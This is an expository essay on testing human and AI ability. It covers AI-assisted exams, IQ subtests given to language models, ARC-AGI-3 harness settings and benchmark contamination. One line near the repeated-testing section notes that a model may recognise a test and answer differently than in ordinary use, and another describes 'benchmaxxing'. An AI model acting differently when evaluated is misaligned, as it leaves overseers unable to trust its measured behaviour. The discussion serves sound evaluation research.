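*‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) describes a more extreme case at Brown University in 2026. In an economics course, 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home exam that was meant to be closed-book, and 40 of them got full marks. The professor, Roberto Serrano, suspected widespread use of ChatGPT and held the final in person. The 59 students who came averaged 48. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* adds that only a handful got close to their take-home marks. Some of the drop may be because the final was a different exam, taken under more pressure. But even if every student had been honest, the take-home exam couldn't have shown which of the 40 students with full marks was best.

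### Solo ability and ability with AI

A score earned with AI could measure something worth knowing, even if it seems a poor measure of what a person can do alone, because most people who use AI at work will keep using it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, therefore estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

Their method builds on item response theory, a family of models that places people and items on one scale. In the simplest version, if a person has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the chance p of a right answer is given by ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b. A person with an ability of 1 has about a 73 percent chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 and about a 27 percent chance of solving an item of difficulty 2. Because the model accounts for difficulty, it can be used to compare people who answered different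 items. For answers given with AI, a second ability, κ, replaces θ. Two people with the same θ can have different values of κ.

The data came from 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23, as Riedl and Weidmann summarise. People with high solo ability still did best with AI, but those with low solo ability gained the most. (By the weaker interaction hypothesis, that would make a chatbot a fair accommodation for people who reason badly, which is one more reason to distrust the hypothesis.)

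*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) tests whether θ and κ are different abilities by comparing how well models with one and two abilities predict answers. The two-ability model scored 50.9 units higher (standard error 10.2) on expected log predictive density, a measure of predictive accuracy. A difference of about five standard errors is strong evidence that one number isn't enough to describe a person's ability, but the two abilities could still correlate highly and rank people similarly.

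The researchers also found that people who were better at working out what others know and think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports no benefit from AI for people at the zero point of that scale. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data also fit a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm.

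When people are tested both with and without AI, the order can matter, because a solo score taken straight after an assisted one may be too low. In an experiment that Carnegie Mellon University describes, half the participants had a GPT-5 assistant for about ten minutes, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. Their solve rate on those problems was roughly 20 percent lower than that of people who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped problems twice as often. An assisted score is also a poor substitute for a solo one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI systematically overestimated how they did later without it.

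### Whether the tool is part of the taker

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can count as part of the person who uses it. They compare Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks the address up in his notebook. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They reason that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside. They add conditions, which Otto meets: he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it says. If they are right, taking Otto's notebook away before a memory test is more like giving Inga a drug that blocks recall than like stopping him from cheating.

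Anna's chatbot does not fit this account well. If she accepts its answers automatically, it meets the condition about trust, but her score is then just the chatbot's score. If she checks the answers and corrects some, we can learn something about her from the score, but she is treating the chatbot as an adviser who might be wrong. We therefore learn the most about Anna from the assisted test when the case for calling the chatbot part of her mind is weakest.

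The more practical objection is that Anna-with-chatbot doesn't stay the same for long. Otto changes his notebook himself, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot from one month to the next. GPT-3.5 scored 149 on the LSAT, better than about 40 percent of human takers, and GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88 percent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a model had reached the maximum of 180 by April 2026. A person's score with GPT-3.5 is a very poor guide to what the same person could do with the 2026 model. Calculators never raised this problem, because every working calculator gives the same answer.

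A tester could fix the model version, but an employer hires a person for years, and that version may be gone within months. A better answer would be evidence that people who do well with one model also do well with the next, which would mean that ability with AI belongs to the person. Two studies hint at this, though neither shows that the same people would do best with a new model. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman turned 396 multiple-choice questions into conversations between people and two language models, and found that a model's accuracy alone failed to predict how accurate people were when they used it. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot on a prediction market, Ming (2026) traced the value of working with AI to differences between the people. A model that makes almost no mistakes on a test would also leave people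 little room to differ.

Showing that the chatbot is part of Anna's mind would not supply the missing evidence, because the norms and job-performance studies used to interpret her matrix score came from people whose minds did not include a chatbot.

### What to report with an assisted score

A tester who reports an assisted score should give the tool's name, its exact version and the date, and say whether the tool could search the web or run code. The tester should also report the time limit, whether people had practised with the tool, whether they had to use it, and what they were told about its accuracy. If nobody supervised the test, the tester should say so, because the "unaided" group may have had help too.

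The report also needs three scores on comparable items: the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. Anna scored 28 out of 30 with the chatbot and 23 alone. If the chatbot gets 20 by itself, the pair did better than either could alone, but if it gets 29, Anna may have talked it out of a correct answer. The formula for her solo IQ would turn the 28 into 130, but using it would compare Anna with a chatbot to people who took the test without one. Until a norm group has taken the test with the same tool, the tester should report the raw score of 28 and limit the claim to new matrices that Anna solves with that version of the chatbot.

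## Setting the test conditions for a language model

An examiner who tests Anna hands her a booklet, reads the instructions from a manual and starts a clock. A language model receives text, sometimes with images, and produces text, so a tester needs software to deliver the items and collect the answers. This software, called the harness, may also store the model's notes, run code that the model writes or give the model another try. Each of these settings can change the score, and some also change what it measures.

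### The Wechsler scale as a set of prompts

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an IQ test that clinicians use. They followed the instructions in the test manual to turn each item into a prompt (the text a model receives). Two clinical psychologists marked the answers, and the researchers compared the scores with norms for people aged 25 to 29.

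Eight of the ten models scored between 132 and 145 on verbal comprehension, where the human average is 100, and nine scored at least 139 on working memory. Of the six models that could also accept images, five scored between 50 and 58 on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.

The researchers had to make many small decisions about wording. They cut a line that limited how often the examiner would repeat a problem, because models often asked for the problem again instead of answering. They left in phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were listening, or that they were text-based assistants and could not hear numbers. An examiner would probably have started again with a person who said that, but these models got no further instructions.

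The researchers left out Block Design, which requires the taker to arrange real cubes, and the processing-speed subtests, which they saw no way to give while staying close enough to the human procedure. A full-scale IQ requires the speed scores, so none of the models got one.

These models are long out of date. The follow-up by Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, again reports Wechsler scores only for models from 2024 and tests newer ones on a different battery. The low scores on pictures are therefore weak evidence about current models, but a tester who gave current models the Wechsler scale would face the same problems.

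### Memory and speed subtests

In the Digit Span subtest, an examiner reads out a list of up to nine digits and the test taker repeats it. The task is hard because each digit is gone once the examiner has said it, whereas a language model has the whole list in its prompt while it writes the answer. All ten models repeated nine digits, which only 17.5 percent of people aged 25 to 29 can do. Even Gemini Nano did it, a small model that scored only 95 on working memory overall. Most people could do it too if they had the digits on paper in front of them, but the subtest would then measure copying.

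Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that access to the full context gave the models an advantage. The lists of up to 1,600 items in their follow-up battery may separate strong models from weak ones, but they don't test memory span, because the model has the whole list in its context. Scores for repeating digits backwards keep more of their meaning, since the test-taker has to rearrange the list as well as retain it. Gemini Nano could repeat only three digits backwards and could not sort even the shortest mixed list of letters and numbers.

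Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, handled memory more carefully. In one of their tests, the taker opens boxes one at a time to look for tokens, and loses points for going back to boxes that can't contain one. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness sent it the full list of earlier moves each time. The researchers also tested 11 people with and without such a list. Their average score was 0.98 out of 1 with it and 0.90 without it, so forgetting seems to explain most of the points that people lost. Several models scored close to zero on a hard picture version even with the list. The human baseline is rough because it comes from only 11 people, but it does cover the same task that the models did.

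Speed subtests are harder to make meaningful for a language model. In the Coding subtest, a person copies symbols as quickly as possible, and the score is informative because people who work faster also tend to do better on tests of other abilities. A model's speed depends on the chips it runs on and on how many other customers the provider is serving, so faster chips would raise its score even if its answers stayed the same.

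For the same reason, a time limit in minutes means little for a model. A tester can instead limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may generate. In the box test, Haznitrama and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens of reasoning per turn. Such a limit can lower a model's score, much as a time limit can lower a slow reader's. On a set of matrix puzzles, two models reasoned for so long that they ran out of tokens, so the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning didn't always help, either. On multiple-choice matrices in text form, the models that could run without it scored higher when it was off.

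### Pictures, wording, answer format and retries

A tester who describes a cell of one of Anna's matrices to a model as "arrow pointing up, two dots" has already picked out the features that matter, which Anna had to do for herself. But if the tester uses the original picture, the model may fail because it misread the figure, and its score is then a poor measure of its reasoning.

Whether a problem is presented in text or pictures can make a large difference to a model's score. The 2026 battery by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues includes two sets of 39 algebra problems about balancing scales, one in text and one in pictures, with the same mathematics. Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the text version but improved much more slowly on the picture version. In the box test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also had the same information as text.

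People showed the opposite pattern on matrices. Nine people averaged 43 percent on a multiple-choice version made of letters and symbols, while people in earlier research averaged 81 percent on a picture version. The two versions had different items, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning, because its definition doesn't tie it to pictures or text. This conclusion seems hasty, because the taker also has to read every item. If people struggle to read one version and models struggle to read the other, the difference between their scores partly reflects reading. A tester who wants to compare their reasoning should give both versions to people and models.

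The answer format matters too. When models had to write out the missing cell instead of choosing from eight options, GPT-5 rose from 54 to 60.5 percent on the same 200 items, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from 69 to 55.5 percent. GPT-5 was therefore far behind in one format and slightly ahead in the other. (Grok 4 Fast was one of the two models without step-by-step reasoning, so this wasn't an even contest in either format.)

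Retries can inflate a multiple-choice score. If a tester allows four independent random guesses per item on Anna's test and counts the item as solved if any guess is right, the expected score rises from about 4 to 30 × (1 − (7/8)⁴), or about 12. Anna had one attempt at each item, so her 23 should be compared with a model's average score over single attempts.

A tester can keep the prompt's wording constant, even though no single wording is the correct one. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives every model the same instructions and output format, with the items in their original order. It repeats the tests over several independent runs in both Chinese and English, and stores each raw answer with the model's identifier and the run number. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores might still change with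 a different wording, so a careful tester would also try a few paraphrases.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its harnesses

The effect of a harness is especially clear in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has human baselines but is not an IQ test, because it doesn't place a score within a norm group's distribution.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out a scoring method that counts actions instead of time, which avoids the problem with speed tests. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap somewhat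 above 100 percent. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the total is the average over all games, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean the AI won 60 percent of the games.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and had to stop after 30 minutes, though they could restart the level they were on. They had no scratch pad and no way to run code.

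Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail several. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level.

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model to win the game and added, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." No leading model reached 1 percent. The foundation kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard, arguing that they partly measure the intelligence of the people who design them. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University built. In another game,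 it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

This policy led to a dispute in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's reply that Sol reached 38.3 percent with two settings in OpenAI's own interface, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the reasoning the model generates before each action, which the official harness discarded. Compaction summarises the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off.

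ARC Prize answered that it used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then said that harnesses made for the benchmark were still off limits, but he accepted general settings available to any customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers.

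OpenAI's case was reasonable because the people tested in San Francisco could remember their thinking from the previous move. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move gives the model a handicap that those people did not have.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses on games from an unpublished set. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness added retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

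| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

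With the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on reasoning effort, although "none" beat "low". Effort hardly mattered with the adapter. Even at "none", Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than its best score with the Standard harness, and at lower cost. The low Standard scores therefore seem to reflect what Astra lost between moves more than an inability to work out the games.

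ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. The adapter seems closer to the conditions people work under in one respect, because people also keep their train of thought, although a stored record is more exact than human memory. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

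The foundation treats code differently. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run programs, and it wrote itself maze solvers and a model of how the guards in one game patrol. The human participants had nothing like this, so ARC Prize describes the results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools". The same reasoning applies to Anna and her chatbot. (Even in the official tests, a model might use tools behind its provider's interface, where the foundation can't see them.)

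News coverage soon mixed up the harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, compares Astra's adapter score of 99.9 percent with Sol's Standard score of 7.8. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

By November 2026 the best models were at or near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Other recent models score far lower, such as xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05. The list gives one figure per model without naming the harness. Its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 is consistent with the adapter results, but its 7.78 for GPT-5.6 is the Standard score, so the list doesn't compare all models under the same conditions.

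The near-perfect scores show that these systems can learn unfamiliar games very efficiently, at least if they hadn't trained on similar ones. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Repeating the test

If Anna took the same 30 matrices twice, she would remember some of them. A language model can start each run with no memory of the last, so a tester can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. The results sometimes vary a lot. Haznitrama and colleagues report that on an easy picture version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A single run could have made the model look either very weak or fairly good.

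*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures consistency. The exam, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and 100 percent when one correct answer in four tries was enough. When models had to succeed every time across repeated runs and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4.

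Much of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each independent try will succeed four times in a row 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent, of the time. But the stricter figure may be more useful to someone who wants to automate a task. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model that scored 92.4 percent as GPT-6.2 Astra, which ARC Prize lists at 100 percent. Even a model with that listing still can't answer elementary questions with complete consistency.

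The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. The exam uses no external tools or agent harnesses, so these errors come from the model itself.

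To estimate a reliability figure like the one for Anna's test, a tester would need repeated scores from many models, not just one, because that figure depends on differences between takers. The tester should also publish every run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in TNW, call rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". No number of runs will help if a model recognises the test as a test and answers differently from how it would in ordinary use.

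## Checking whether the taker has seen the items

A language model's training text may have included a test's items, even if the model remembers nothing from previous times it took the test. Researchers use "contamination" to mean a taker's prior exposure to the items, their answers or close copies of them. People can also have seen a test before, and psychologists have measured how much this affects their scores.

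### Practice and coaching in people

According to *Retesting in selection*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Hausknecht and colleagues, as many as 25 to 50 percent of applicants to employers and schools take an ability test more than once. Across 50 studies with 134,436 participants, scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations on a retest. On Anna's matrix test, that would be 1.3 more right answers, or about 4 IQ points. Coaching made the gains larger. Using an identical form of the test instead of an alternate one also made them larger, as Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) note in a later review. People who gain on an alternate form can't be remembering answers, so they must have become better at that type of problem or more comfortable with the test.

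Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues examined whether such gains reflect g. If practice raised general ability, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest g loadings. *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, an online post, quotes their 2007 summary of earlier studies, which did not show this pattern. In one study, the correlation between a test's g loading and its score gain was −0.87 after coaching, so people tended to improve most on the tests that depend least on g. After practice without coaching, it was −0.08, or almost no relation. In another study of practice, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.86.

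Neither coaching nor practice seems to make people more intelligent, though the evidence is clearer for coaching. If a course raises Anna's IQ score from 115 to 122, an employer shouldn't expect her work to improve. The examiner can usually avoid the problem by asking her whether she has taken the test before and, if so, giving her another form.

### One exposed member in a group

Exposure is more common in groups, because one member who knows an answer can tell the others. If 10 percent of people know an item, a group of four includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. (This assumes that the members' exposure is unrelated. Among colleagues who prepared together, exposure would be concentrated in fewer groups.)

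A leaked item can therefore exaggerate the advantage of groups over individuals. Suppose that people who haven't seen an item solve it 60 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time in groups of four, and that anyone who has seen it gets it right and convinces the group. If 10 percent of people have seen the item, the success rate rises to 64 percent for individuals but to 80 percent for groups, so the apparent benefit of working together grows from 10 points to 16. To prevent this, the tester should ask each member separately before the session whether they recognise the test, and replace the items or the group if anyone does.

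### What a model may have met in training

Asking a language model whether it has seen a test is unreliable, so testers have to look for other evidence. Exposure can take three forms. The training text may contain an item word for word, which lets the model recall the answer. It may contain near copies, such as one of Anna's matrices with triangles in place of arrows. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of other matrix puzzles, none of which is on the test.

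In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a near copy of a test item a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve the copy is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for practices that draw on knowledge of the test's tasks without using its items.

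### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training text for the items. OpenAI, for example, looked for shared runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers don't publish their training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of 23 had published results on public tests without adequately reporting how much of those tests was in the training data.

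Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data because its developers publish it. They converted 260 gigabytes of text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, retrieved the passages closest to each test item, and used other language models to judge which were near copies. They found at least one near copy of every item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and of 76 percent of the items in CodeForces, a set of contest problems. These figures are probably too low, since the search covered only 1 percent of the text from the first stage of training.

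String matching would have caught very few of these copies. The best single method removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces copies. All the methods together removed 11 percent of them and less than 1 percent of the MBPP copies. Olmo's developers had filtered their data, but one training set still contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the items in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. They have since fixed this. A developer's statement that it removed test items from its training data is therefore only modestly reassuring.

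### Private items and newly written ones

A tester can also keep the items off the internet, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore kept two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation has shown commercial models the "semi-private" set, which could therefore have leaked, but not the private set.

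Test takers can practise on similar puzzles even when the test items are secret. The foundation publishes 400 training puzzles in the same format, and the team that won its 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated data. Even with this practice, the team scored only 24 percent on the private set. Chollet and colleagues still think that models' reasoning depends on how well their training covers the domain, and that this has produced new forms of contamination.

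If the original items are public, the tester can write new ones like them and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 36 of 40 public matrices right (90 percent) and 28 of 40 new ones (70 percent). The gap is 20 points, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or 8.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. The model probably does worse on the new items, but the difference could be very small or very large. With 400 items in each set and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 15 to 25 points.

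Even a precisely measured gap between scores on the public and new items doesn't prove contamination, because the new items may be harder. The tester should check this by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. If they average 75 percent on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, but if they average 75 percent on the public items and 60 on the new ones, it could explain most of it. Conversely, new items that are slightly too easy would hide real contamination.

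### Tracking AI's two item sets

Tracking AI, a website that gives IQ tests to language models, uses one public test and one private test. The public one is a matrix test on an open web page, where Mensa Norway directs people to its main site for "a controlled test". Anyone can copy the puzzles or discuss the answers online. Tracking AI has not published the private one, which it calls the offline test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes the offline test as 100 pattern-recognition questions and says that Tracking AI scores both tests against a human average of 100.

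When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored 136 on the public Mensa test and 116 on the offline test. CryptoSlate suggested that the Mensa format might suit o3 better or that o3 might have seen the questions before. The gap is 1.33 standard deviations, about five times what people typically gain from retaking a test. But the gap also depends on the norms of both tests. If the offline questions are harder than the scoring assumes, every model will do worse on them, whether or not it has seen the public ones. To rule this out, someone would have to give both tests to the same people.

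Scores on the public test kept rising, and Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147. On the offline test, no model passed 130 until July 2026, when several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136, including versions that took the test as images. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable was next at 130, while Claude 4.8 Opus and another version of GPT-5.6 scored between about 117 and 123. By then, models had passed 140 on the public test, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). In September, a headline on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), announced a maximum score of 151 on a Mensa test.

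News reports announced an "IQ of 136" twice in fifteen months, but the second result is much better evidence. Answers to the Norwegian puzzles that were circulating online may have helped o3 reach its 136, but they can't directly explain why the best offline score rose from o3's 116 to GPT-5.6's 136. We can now learn little from the public test. If 151 is its highest possible score, a model will get 151 whether it remembers every answer or works them all out.

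The offline test has weaknesses too. Tracking AI has presumably been sending the questions to developers' servers since at least April 2025, which makes them semi-private in the ARC Prize sense. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust what the site says about their difficulty. Pattern puzzles are also very common, and a model could have practised on thousands of others. The result is still reasonable evidence that GPT-5.6 can solve new puzzles of this kind, though it's unclear what an IQ of 136 means for a taker outside the norm group.

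### The dispute over letter strings

Altering an existing item is often a more direct test of memory than writing a new one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic. If a small change alters the question's meaning, a model that remembers the original will tend to give the old answer, while a model that reasons should adjust. If the tester only rewords the question, the reasoning model should still get it right, but the remembering one may fail. For example, if the school that orders 36 boxes of 47 pencils now orders 38 boxes, a model that still answers 1,692 instead of 1,786 has probably recalled the old item.

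Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data, so they tested it on letter-string analogies based on altered alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with 263 people and three models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did much worse with the altered ones. On the hardest problems, people and models all did badly, with people getting 26 percent right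 and GPT-4 about 20 percent.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested their explanation that the models were failing at counting rather than analogy. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used only to find the positions.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning first, which may also have helped. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so trouble finding positions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

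Another of their results is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues had invented digit matrices, in which the taker completes a three-by-three grid of numbers, and argued that GPT-3 couldn't have seen anything like them. Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's went from 72 to 77. GPT-4 could find the empty cell, and located it correctly in all nine trials of a separate check. When Lewis and Mitchell kept the original layout but replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 still got 79 percent right.

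Both sides were therefore partly right. GPT-4 could solve matrices it had never seen, but its ability was narrower than you would expect from a person with the same score. Its skill seems to have depended on the usual layout, in which the answer comes last. That makes some sense for a program that learned by predicting how a text continues.

Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason step by step, and results varied even among the models of the time. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, describes another analogy task on which Claude 3 matched people but GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not.

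### Altered items and newer models

In *VeRA* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues gave altered items to 16 newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had GPT-5 turn each problem from several mathematics tests into a short program that produces new versions with different numbers, names or wording and calculates the correct answers. Experts checked and accepted all 220 new problems from the three harder tests.

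| Test | Original problems (% correct) | New versions (% correct) | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.2 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3 | 57.3 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 16 of 16 |

AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is even more widely known, but the models solve it easily. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. Accuracy clearly fell only on the tests that were both hard and well known, and it fell twice as far on the 2024 AIME as on the 2025 one, which had been in circulation for less time. Familiarity with the problems would produce this pattern. In one failure, a model treated a grid as square because it had been square in the original problem.

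The effect was large enough to change rankings. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on the original AIME 2024 problems to twelfth on the new versions.

Scores could also drop because contest writers choose numbers that lead to a neat solution, and new numbers make the problem messier. The steady scores on Beyond-AIME count against this, but its problems may depend less on the choice of numbers, and Cheng and colleagues didn't give the new versions to people. They report a 95 percent interval of 11 to 17 points for the drop on AIME 2024. The interval accounts for differences between models but not for the contest having only 30 problems, so the true uncertainty is larger. A better test, which Cheng and colleagues propose, is to repeat the comparison with a contest held after all the models had finished training. If familiarity is the cause, changing the numbers in that contest shouldn't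 lower accuracy.

The GSM8K result also shows that altered items can fail to detect exposure. A model may have memorised every original problem and still solve the new versions because it can do school arithmetic anyway. A stable score means only that exposure didn't inflate the result much.

*MemoReason* (2026) altered facts instead of sums. Nine models answered questions about documents that contained either the original names or fictitious ones. All nine did significantly worse on the fictitious documents when the change altered the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. The models' knowledge of the real world apparently helped them with the original documents and misled them about the fictitious ones, even though the documents contained everything they needed.

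### Whether practice on the item type is cheating

A model can pass all these checks if it has practised heavily on the same type of item without seeing the test items themselves. A text search finds no copies. Private items, new items and items with altered numbers still belong to the type it has practised, so its scores on them show no suspicious drop. Altering an item can expose narrow practice only if it changes the type, as moving the empty cell did.

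Spiesberger and colleagues showed this with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half of the 250 items, and its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both halves. Someone who compared the copied items with the others would have found no difference and might have concluded that the copies had not raised the score. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed near copies into ordinary training data at about the rate they had found in Olmo's training data. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half than the same models trained without the copies.

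To catch this, a tester needs a different test of the same ability. Olmo 3 did no better than before on a set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had learned MuSR and not reasoning in general. Its earlier score on those puzzles was 28 percent, though, and guessing would get about 24, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. But training on near copies of MBPP problems also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55 to 67 percent, so that practice seems to have taught a broader skill.

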